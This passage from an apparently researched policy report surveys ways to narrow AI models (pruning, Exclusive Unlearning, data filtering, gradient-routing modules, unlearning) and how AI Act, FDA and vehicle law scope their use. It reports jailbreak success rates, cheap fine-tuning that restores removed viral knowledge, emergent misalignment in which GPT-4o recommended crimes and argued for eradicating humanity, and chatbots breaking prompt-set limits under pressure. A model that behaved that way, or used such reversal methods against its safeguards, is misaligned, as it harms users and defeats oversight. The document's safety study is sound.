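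These comparisons favour pruning partly because they leave out the computation someone else had already used to train the general model. Michaud and colleagues also tested the pruned digit and Python models only on the wanted task, so their experiments show that pruning makes models smaller but not whether it makes them narrow. Commercial developers already use pruning just to make models smaller. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of small general models made by repeatedly pruning a larger one and then distilling from a teacher, which took far less computation than training each from scratch.

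How far pruning could go depends on what makes general models capable. If a general model is largely a collection of separate skills, developers should in principle be able to transfer the ones they want to a small model. But if its performance comes from applying a single method to everything, Michaud and colleagues expect that it could be hard to make narrow models as strong as general ones. The Python result doesn't settle which is true, since a model can have separate skills and still spread each across many neurons.

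### Forgetting everything except medicine

Most research on unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge, which is the subject of the next section. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, reversed the approach. They specified what a general language model should keep and tried to make it forget everything else. Their training minimised a combined loss:

L = λ × L_forget + (1 − λ) × L_retain

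L_forget = average of log p(x), over text x that the model itself generates

L_retain = average of −log p(x), over the examples to keep

Here p(x) is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text. Minimising the second term is ordinary fine-tuning, which makes the chosen medical answers more probable. Minimising the first term makes the model's own typical output less probable, until every possible next token is about equally likely and the model produces gibberish. Because that typical output is a rough sample of everything the model can do, nobody has to list the abilities to remove. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms, and the researchers used 0.6 for most models. When the output comes close to gibberish, the finished system replaces it with a fixed refusal.

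They applied the method to four small general models, using a set of medical instructions and answers as the material to keep. They then tested the models on medical questions and on harmful requests, both plain and inside jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, for example through role play. The table gives the results for the smallest Llama model tested and for OLMo-2-7B, the largest of the four models.

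| Model | Medical questions answered correctly | Harmful requests that succeeded | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 36.7% | 7.0% | 52.5% |
| – after ordinary medical fine-tuning | 38.2% | 16.0% | 48.6% |
| – after Exclusive Unlearning | 36.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B, original | 50.6% | 0.0% | 29.2% |
| – after ordinary medical fine-tuning | 48.0% | 6.0% | 45.9% |
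| – after Exclusive Unlearning | 47.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The models kept most of their medical ability and almost never gave a harmful answer. GPT-5 judged their answers to open-ended medical questions to be about as good as those of the ordinarily fine-tuned models. But they did not have much medical ability to lose, since 36% on multiple-choice questions is not far above guessing.

The same method worked when the researchers chose mathematics as the domain to keep. The small Llama's score on school-level word problems rose from 13% to 43%, slightly more than ordinary fine-tuning achieved, and no harmful request or jailbreak succeeded. OLMo-2-7B, which was already good at these problems, stayed at about 71%.

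The medical models were much narrower than the originals, but not completely so. OLMo-2-7B's score on the school word problems fell from 71% to 0.4%, but its score on easy science questions with four options fell only from 76% to 48%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The requests the models could still handle often concerned health or biology. This could be a weakness if the concern is engineered viruses, because dangerous biological knowledge may be close enough to medicine to remain in the model.

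Sasaki and colleagues also tested whether they needed a general model. They trained the Llama-3.2-1B architecture from random weights on 40,000 of the medical examples. Its scores were close to zero, and its answers were strings such as "the the the the". A version trained on 40,000 mathematics examples did little better. They concluded that the method has to start from a pretrained model.

That conclusion holds for a developer with only 40,000 examples. With vastly more data, a model can be trained on one domain from random weights, as Comet and AlphaGeometry2's geometry-only model were. The small medical dataset could not teach a model to use language, which the Llama and OLMo models had already learned from general text.

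This is a problem for anyone who hopes that training specifications will lead to fewer general-purpose models. The medical model made by Exclusive Unlearning is fairly narrow, but somebody had to train a general model first, and the original weights still exist. If a law classed such models as narrow based only on their final training data, there would still be demand for general models. One general model could be the starting point for hundreds of narrow products, so companies might train fewer general models, but they would still train some. A specification for such a product should therefore name the parent model and count the parent's training computation as well.

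The forgetting was also fragile. After the researchers fine-tuned one of their models on 400 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers, attacks succeeded about 40% of the time. They infer that the original training suppressed the harmful abilities but did not erase them, and they recommend the method only for models that nobody will train further. A hospital that later fine-tuned its assistant to write discharge letters might undo the narrowing by accident.

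### Side effects of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can unintentionally make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. As the table above shows, training on ordinary medical instructions made both models more likely to answer such requests and made OLMo-2-7B more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

Training a model on bad data in one domain can make it behave badly in others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity.

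In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and found it in other fields. They wrote questions in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and generated correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on incorrect answers in any of these areas, but not after fine-tuning on correct ones. One version trained on incorrect answers about car maintenance recommended robbing a bank when a user needed money. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, which is worrying for medical data, where subtle errors are hard to spot. When the training data mixed correct and incorrect answers, the result depended on the proportion that were incorrect. Naturally occurring human-written data caused broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly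 incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with.

To find a cause, the team used a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into features. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers less common. GPT-4o seems to have already learned from general text what a malicious character sounds like, and the bad advice seems to have made it respond more like that character.

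If that is right, a model trained from scratch on medical codes should be largely immune. Wrong labels would make its triage worse, but it would have no malicious characters to draw on and no way to recommend crimes such as bank robbery. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested such a model. It is still one of the better arguments for specifying the starting weights, because two assistants trained on the same flawed hospital data could fail in very different ways if they started from different weights.

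The strength of the effect depends heavily on the model. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight general models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, leaving out questions from the same field as the training data. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same questions with good answers, and those models scored close to zero. The highest and lowest averages may partly reflect other causes. Ministral also lost general ability, which could have raised its score, and the fine-tuning method may have affected Qwen less because of its unusual architecture. The researchers also ran each combination of model and dataset only once.

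Other results suggest that the effect is real but fragile. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that it varies from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which answers will be misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data.

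Wang and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples completely reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code. But in experiments by Rao and colleagues, similarly rapid recoveries largely disappeared when the researchers controlled for answer length. A hospital supplier should not assume that brief fine-tuning on harmless examples will repair a model.

Mixing in ordinary conversation from the start may work better. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes fine-tuning two general models on three kinds of bad advice, with general chat making up half of the training data. Only one of the six resulting models showed significant misalignment, giving bad answers 18% of the time. But a supplier that fine-tunes a general model for triage might have to add thousands of conversations about films and holidays to keep it well behaved, which a strict data clause allowing only medical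 data would forbid.

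## Capability limits: removing chosen abilities from a general model

Exclusive Unlearning starts from a list of abilities a model should keep. Most work on capability limits instead lists the abilities to remove, so the model keeps any that are missing from the list. For example, a model that can do everything except virology can still attack computer networks.

D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Not Knowing*, distinguish selective limits on a model from universal ones. To find out whether ignorance could make models more inventive, they made small language models that were normal except for having little knowledge of one topic, such as vaccination or dental hygiene. Other researchers have limited a model's entire knowledge to that of a fifth-grade pupil or to what was known by 1900. Even a single topic proved hard to delimit. Fluoride, for example, belongs to dental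 care, but a model ignorant of dentistry should still be able to describe its many other uses.

A developer can withhold a chosen ability from a general model by leaving the relevant text out of the training data, by confining the knowledge during training to a part of the network that can be removed, or by having the model unlearn it afterwards.

### Leaving the data out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a general language model. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of the documents passed, and the strict version of the filter discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier checked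 the flagged documents in the final part of the training data and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

The team tested the models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard question set, compared with 25% for guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that didn't show the options together. On that version, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

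The ignorance was also fairly durable. When the team fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed, they resisted relearning the knowledge more than ten times longer than models whose knowledge the team had suppressed after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly restored the knowledge in the suppressed models but restored none of it in the filtered ones.

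Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the protection would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to get than the computing. The hazardous-biology documents they used belong to a collection of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

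Filtering whole documents also discards useful text, such as an article about hydroponic lettuce that mentions salmonella only once. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not. One version of the method let the model read the medical tokens but did not train it to predict them, and the other replaced them with a placeholder.

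The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than normal on biology, with no loss in other subjects. One filtered model produced the false statement that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

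Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger than the ones tested. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses. Small increases in labelling errors made their filter much less effective. They also used labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, and a company training the world's most capable model would have no better model to label its data.

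### A DNA model without viruses

Evo 2, a DNA language model, is the best-known specialised model with a deliberate gap in its training data. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, to make the model less useful for engineering dangerous viruses.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this had worked by comparing Evo 2's predictions about mutations in human viruses with laboratory measurements. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking, Evo 2 scored 0.034. After fine-tuning on viral genomes it scored 0.164, close to the score of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses.

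The original Evo 2 already contained much of this information. Wei and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the model's internal activity, using a small sample of the laboratory measurements, and reached a correlation of 0.159 without changing the model. Viruses use the same genetic code as the organisms they infect, so a model trained on other genomes may learn much that also applies to them. The correlation is still weak, and Wei and colleagues do not think Evo 2 poses a real-world threat at present.

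The knowledge spread more easily between closely related viruses. When the researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on all but one species in a genus (a group of closely related species), it soon handled the missing species about as well as harmless DNA. When they left out a whole genus, the model's performance on that genus improved only modestly in one case and not significantly in the other. Excluding a single dangerous species therefore achieves little if its close relatives remain in the training data.

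Nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so these tests cannot show how much the exclusion achieved. Maiwald and colleagues ran that comparison with protein models, training some on all known proteins and others without viral ones. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins improved 36% as much as the unfiltered models at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. For other proteins, they improved 99% as much. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, which includes HIV. The team trained each model only once.

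Restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, so the data shortage that O'Brien and colleagues hope for does not exist here. Even fine-tuning on laboratory data about non-viral proteins restored part of the ability. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the most dangerous data. Their results partly support controlling data, since a model's skill with a family of viruses depended largely on having been trained on that family.

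### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A vaccine laboratory may need knowledge of virology that a triage desk does not, and training a separate filtered model for each customer would be very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM, which trains one model with removable modules.

A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, GRAM adds a small module for every restricted subject alongside the main block, or core. The output of these parts is:

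output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

Here x is the input to the layer, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the training text is about virology, the training program turns on the virology module and always updates it, but updates the rest of the network only sometimes. Most of what is specific to virology therefore ends up in the module. When the text is ordinary, the program updates the core and occasionally turns on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer can remove virology by setting its m to 0.

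The team trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens from four restricted subjects. These were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language that stood in for a company's private code. With its modules turned on or off, this one model performed about as well as separate models trained on filtered data, both on the subjects it kept and on those it lost. It also resisted fine-tuning better than models that had unlearned a subject after training. Providing five versions took a fifth of the computation needed to train five filtered models. The results held in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

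GRAM did much better than filtering when only some of the restricted text had labels. A filter lets unlabelled virology into the training data, where the whole network learns from it. The essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* gives this tolerance of labelling mistakes as a reason to prefer gradient routing, the general technique behind GRAM. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied the technique to models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, but to remove unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge.

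A developer that uses GRAM still has the complete model. If it publishes the weights, it has to delete the restricted modules first, because anyone who has those modules can turn them on.

### Unlearning after training

Filtering and GRAM both have to be planned before training. For a model that already exists, the developer has to rely on unlearning. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove the ability to write code by deleting neurons. They gave each neuron a score:

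score = average activity on code ÷ average activity on general text

They then deleted the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores, and repeated. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, reducing accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by 20%. If they stopped when general accuracy had fallen by 5%, accuracy on code had fallen by only about 35%. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was even harder, presumably because the languages have much in common.

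Newer methods usually retrain the network instead, scrambling its internal activity when it reads hazardous text and trying to preserve that activity otherwise. This can work well as long as nobody alters the model. One such method, circuit breaking, did better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions that O'Brien and colleagues used, but the suppressed knowledge came back after the models were trained on Wikipedia. When Rathi and Radford tested a similar method on their largest model, it needed only one-thirteenth as much medical text to catch up with an ordinary model as the one trained with placeholders did.

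D'Ambrosio and colleagues found that standard unlearning methods tended to make their models incoherent or make them refuse questions on the topic being removed. They had more success fine-tuning for longer than usual on data that never mentioned the topic, until the model's knowledge of it faded. They expected some surface knowledge to remain. That does not matter for brainstorming but could matter for hazardous biology.

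### Can a model do everything but X?

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that policymakers expect too much of unlearning. It distinguishes removing the influence of particular training data from suppressing particular outputs. People often assume that doing one achieves the other.

A company cannot locate one training document in a model's weights and delete it, as it could a customer's record in a database. The dependable way to remove the document is to train a new model without it. Even then, a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still be able to draw something very like him, because models combine what they have learned from many sources. "How to synthesize a toxic molecule" is a similarly broad idea, with no definite set of documents to delete.

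Suppressing outputs avoids having to find the right documents, but it cannot control what people do with the outputs that remain. The same paragraph about how a virus spreads could help a nurse or an attacker. Bogen and colleagues conclude that unlearning can support legal and policy goals but cannot guarantee that they are met.

Later experiments weaken part of this argument. Training a new model without a subject costs little extra if the developer plans for it, and GRAM can provide several versions from a single training run. Removing text about a subject also removed more ability in it than the Spiderman example might suggest. The models Rathi and Radford trained did not infer medicine from the biology in their training data, and larger models fell further behind their unfiltered equivalents. "Everything but X" now looks like a reasonable approximation when X is a body of specialised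 facts.

Other results support Bogen and colleagues. Wei and colleagues found information about viruses in a model that had never been trained on the relevant genomes. The successful methods also mostly avoid deleting anything from a finished model, which is the task Bogen and colleagues considered difficult. The experiments measure knowledge with exam questions and prediction scores, which are weak evidence of whether a person could do harm with the model's help.

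### How missing knowledge returns

A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information if someone supplies it later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. A search tool could supply such documents automatically, so connecting a filtered model to the web gives it access to more knowledge. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood both supplied documents and fine-tuning.

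O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper with a search tool could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. A developer that controls access to the model can also benefit from this weakness by connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive research only for users it trusts, so that a vaccine laboratory could use the same model as everyone else.

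New training also brings knowledge back. The developer can prevent this only while it keeps the weights private, since it cannot recall published copies.

A capable model might also rederive the knowledge that was removed. One reply in *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, an online discussion of the method, is that a model that has to rederive virology needs more computation and is still no more dangerous than one that already knows it. Rathi and Radford add that the model would have to reason at length about the forbidden subject, which would give monitoring software more to detect. These arguments hold only if someone is monitoring the model. AI systems have also become much better at original scientific work since researchers ran most of these experiments.

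### Limiting hazards and limiting breadth

All these methods leave the model general. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did about as well as unfiltered ones on tests covering 53 subjects outside biology, including law, history and philosophy. O'Brien and colleagues count this as a success because they want to make it safer to publish general models, but someone who wants fewer general models might not. If a law required developers to remove a few hazardous abilities, they could do so with perhaps 1% more computation and still sell the model to almost any customer. Regulators and customers would also have one less reason to object to it, so capability limits of this kind probably make general models more acceptable without making them rarer.

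Capability limits may still be worth having, since a missing ability is safer than one the model has only been told not to use. But removing hazardous knowledge mainly addresses one of the harms that concern Aguirre, new weapons. It does little about the replacement of workers or the concentration of power, which depend on how many useful things a model can do.

Filtering may not do much to prevent loss of control either. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents but not for general tendencies. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate. Planning and persuasion are probably hard to filter out too, since a model can learn them from novels, emails and business reports as well as textbooks.

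A law could instead limit the breadth of a model's abilities. Such a limit would have to allow a triage model to be excellent at medicine while keeping it poor at almost everything else. A universal limit such as fifth-grade knowledge would leave a model weak but still broad, since it could cover every school subject at that level.

Roland and colleagues offer a possible way to measure this. They call the set of abilities that a model has its capability profile, and they score each subject by a compute ratio:

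compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to match the limited model on that subject ÷ training the ordinary model received in full

A ratio of 1 means the limited model is as good as the ordinary one, and a ratio near 0 means it has learned almost nothing about the subject. A regulator could list 50 fields and require a medical model to stay below a certain ratio in all but a few of them. To catch dormant abilities, the inspector could give the model a small, fixed amount of extra training in each field before measuring it, as Roland and colleagues did.

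Setting the limit would be difficult because subjects overlap. In a smaller experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models on children's stories and withheld certain topics. For stories about deadlines, one of the withheld topics, the filtered model still had a compute ratio of 0.65, and GRAM with its deadline module turned off had 0.61. Most of the words in a story about a deadline are ordinary English, which the models had learned from other stories. A triage model that can read a nurse's notes would likewise show some measured ability in law and history just from knowing English. The regulator would have to subtract this shared ability, perhaps by comparing the model with one trained only on simple general text.

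The measure also needs an ordinary model trained on everything, so somebody has to build a general model to show that another one is narrow. The regulator could reuse one reference model for many tests, but a ratio of 0.1 would represent more ability each time the regulator adopted a better reference model. The ratio also measures how well a model predicts text about a field, which is different from how well it can do work in that field.

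Even with a good measure, removing fields one at a time is an awkward way to make a model narrow. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded over 8% of the documents to remove one part of biology. Filters for 50 fields would overlap, but together they could remove much of the training data. The model would still keep every ability outside those fields. A developer that wanted a medical model would do better to choose which data to keep, as Comet's developers did.

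## Deployment scope in law: intended purpose, intended use and operating conditions

Deployment scope restricts what people may do with a model without changing the model's abilities. Regulators have long approved drugs and medical devices for stated uses, and the EU AI Act, American medical device law and the rules for automated vehicles apply the same idea to AI. Under all three, the company that sells the product writes the scope. They differ in whom the scope binds and in what happens when someone goes beyond it.

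### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Regulators look for the purpose in the advertising as well as in the instructions and technical documents, so advertising claims can widen a product's scope beyond what its manual describes.

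The purpose determines how much of the Act applies. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, including screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and sorting emergency patients. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions. Having a person check the output does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft for consultation in May 2026, and even the final version will not be binding.

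Some systems with a listed use are exempt from the duties because they do so little. Article 6(3) exempts, for example, a system that performs only a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a person to assess, as long as it does not profile people. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that shows the commander at a disaster site the casualties' locations and body temperatures. The tool would lose the exemption if it also ranked the casualties. This is one of the few places where the Act directly rewards narrowness. Suppliers cannot gain the exemption by splitting a high-risk product into several limited modules, because the Commission would assess the modules together, even if they were separate AI agents.

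The provider of a high-risk system has to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as those of normal use. Such misuse conflicts with the intended purpose but may well result from ordinary human behaviour. For instance, a tired nurse might ask a triage assistant for a drug dose.

Under *Article 25*, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider is no longer responsible for that particular system. This applies to general-purpose systems too. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives the example of a company whose staff use Microsoft's Copilot to screen CVs although Microsoft's policy forbids it. The company could become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. Scannell, of the law firm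 William Fry, thinks the rule could be a "massive time bomb". It is unclear whether one employee's misuse would be enough to change a system's purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the subject.

The new provider needs information that only the original one has. Article 25, as amended in July 2026, requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A company that sells a general assistant therefore has a reason to forbid high-risk uses in writing, since this moves the duties to the customer and excuses the company from helping. A supplier that openly builds a high-risk product on another company's model is better off, because the two must agree in writing what information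 and access the supplier will get.

### Finding a purpose for a general model

Gstrein and colleagues found general-purpose AI hard to place in risk classes based on use. AI agents make this harder, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). An agent that chooses its own steps may do something its provider never described.

In its draft guidelines, the Commission treats a system's breadth as the provider's choice. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the whole system would be high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not prevent this if the provider's examples or advertising promoted them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and thinks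 providers may find it hard to rebut.

If the final guidelines keep this rule, companies will have to describe general products more carefully but will have much less reason to change them. A provider can exclude CV screening by editing its documents and advertisements, while building an assistant that cannot screen CVs is a difficult engineering problem.

The Act also imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, whatever anyone uses it for. Besides the documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary mentioned earlier, Article 53 requires the provider to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm through the many products that use them. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took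 more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

These duties suit a technology without a fixed purpose, because the regulator does not need to know what a model is for, but they don't restrict what it may be used for. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the Act has only a few specific rules on how companies that build on general-purpose models may use them commercially. The developer of a narrow model avoids these duties, but this advantage is probably small compared with being able to sell one model to every industry.

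Nobody yet knows how well the high-risk rules work, because they have never applied. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that going ahead would have made compliance much more expensive. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the cut-off date can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

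The same amendment includes a ban that does not depend only on the declared purpose. From 2 December 2026, providers may not sell systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, and also other systems if their design, training or capabilities make such output foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the provider has not added reasonable safeguards. A company that sells a general image generator can't avoid the ban by disclaiming the use. The Parliament and Council say that providers may still develop the underlying ability, so the ban restricts products and their safeguards. Because the ban names one kind of harm, legislators who wanted to limit a triage assistant to triage in the same way would have to name everything else it might do.

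### Intended use in American device law

In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges this intent from evidence such as the label, the advertising, the product's design and the way the maker sells it. The FDA authorises a device for a stated use. A maker that promotes the device for anything else without a new authorisation breaks the law, and the FDA can send a warning letter, seize the product or go to court.

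The scope doesn't bind doctors in the same way. Federal law stops the FDA from interfering when a practitioner uses a lawfully sold device for another condition, and the device does not gain a new intended use merely because its maker knows about this. So an American hospital could use an authorised triage tool on kinds of patients the tool was never tested on without breaking device law, although it might face a malpractice claim. The AI Act is stricter. A hospital must follow the provider's instructions and can become the provider itself if it changes the system's intended purpose.

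A general chatbot usually stays outside device law because its maker does not offer it for medical use. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a systematic review from 2025, describes this as a gap through which language models have entered medical practice. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review from 2026, notes that the public increasingly relies on general chatbots for health decisions, although the makers tell people not to. EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that ECRI, an American non-profit that studies patient safety, ranked the misuse of chatbots in healthcare as the top health technology hazard of 2026.

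Software for health professionals can also qualify for an exemption that Congress created in 2016. The software must support a professional's decision, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying on them. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly. It treated software as a device if the software gave a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, or was meant for emergencies, when there is little time to check its reasoning.

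Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether general models could stay within these limits. Their preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), describes the method. They told GPT-4 and Llama-3 that each was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office, had no FDA authorisation, and could offer supporting information but not specific instructions, especially in an emergency. They asked first about preventive care, then about an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, and finally sent a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They ran five medical scenarios five times each, so each model gave 25 answers to each kind of request.

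Both models followed the rules in their final answers about preventive care, although Llama-3 sometimes started to break them before replacing its text with an apology. In the emergencies, GPT-4 broke the rules every time and Llama-3 did so 52% of the time. After the intern's plea, GPT-4 broke them 80% of the time and Llama-3 36%. Some of the advice, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, was suitable only for trained staff. Weissman and colleagues judged all of the advice clinically appropriate, but that is hard to reconcile with their own list of recommendations, in which Llama-3's advice for both anaphylaxis and an opioid overdose is to give aspirin.

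The study is small, both models are now old, and the researchers relied on a single written instruction, without any of the filters a commercial supplier might add. But it shows how poorly a legal limit on use can work when it exists only as text in a prompt. It is not obvious that the models should have complied, because a chatbot that followed its instructions and refused to tell a bystander about naloxone during an overdose might have let someone die.

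Weissman and colleagues suggest two opposing approaches. Developers could find better ways to keep a language model within an approved use, or the FDA could create a new kind of authorisation for "generalized" decision support, perhaps by assessing the company instead of each device. The second option would be convenient for developers of general models and would remove one of the main legal reasons to build a tool for a single condition. They acknowledge that nobody knows how best to test the safety of a product with such a broad use.

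The FDA has sometimes disregarded a company's disclaimer. In July 2025 it sent Whoop, which makes fitness bands, a warning letter about a feature that estimated blood pressure. Whoop called it a wellness feature, but the FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently connected with diagnosing high blood pressure, whatever the company said about it. In January 2026, however, the agency issued new guidance that allows some blood-pressure estimates in wellness products.

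On the same day, the FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a professional a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. It still treats software for time-critical decisions as a device. Both changes widen the range of products that companies can sell without authorisation, and those products have no approved use to stay within.

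Some critics want the FDA to pay more attention to what chatbots do. Martin and Peile, writing for a health law centre at Harvard, argue that ChatGPT Health is an unregulated medical device because its real intended use includes diagnosing people from their symptoms. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) argues similarly about chatbots that act as therapists. Regulating by function would close the gap that disclaimers leave. It would also subject a general model to the law of every profession it can imitate, so its developer would have to obtain many authorisations or block many uses. People who want fewer general systems might welcome that.

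### Operating conditions for automated vehicles

The manufacturer of an automated vehicle defines its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Whether the vehicle has to stay within that domain depends on how much of the driving the system does.

When a system drives without a person watching the road, the limit can be built into the vehicle. Before deploying such vehicles in California, a manufacturer must state their operational design domain and certify that they cannot drive autonomously outside it. In 2023 the state allowed Mercedes-Benz to offer Drive Pilot, a system that drivers can activate only on certain highways, in daylight and at up to 40 miles an hour.

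Driver-assistance systems need constant supervision, and the law has mostly let drivers decide where to use them. Tesla told drivers in its manuals to use Autosteer, the part of its Autopilot system that keeps the car in its lane, on highways without cross traffic. The software also worked on many other roads. In 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. A very similar crash killed another Tesla driver in Florida in 2019. Tesla told the Board that such limits did not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where its use is acceptable.

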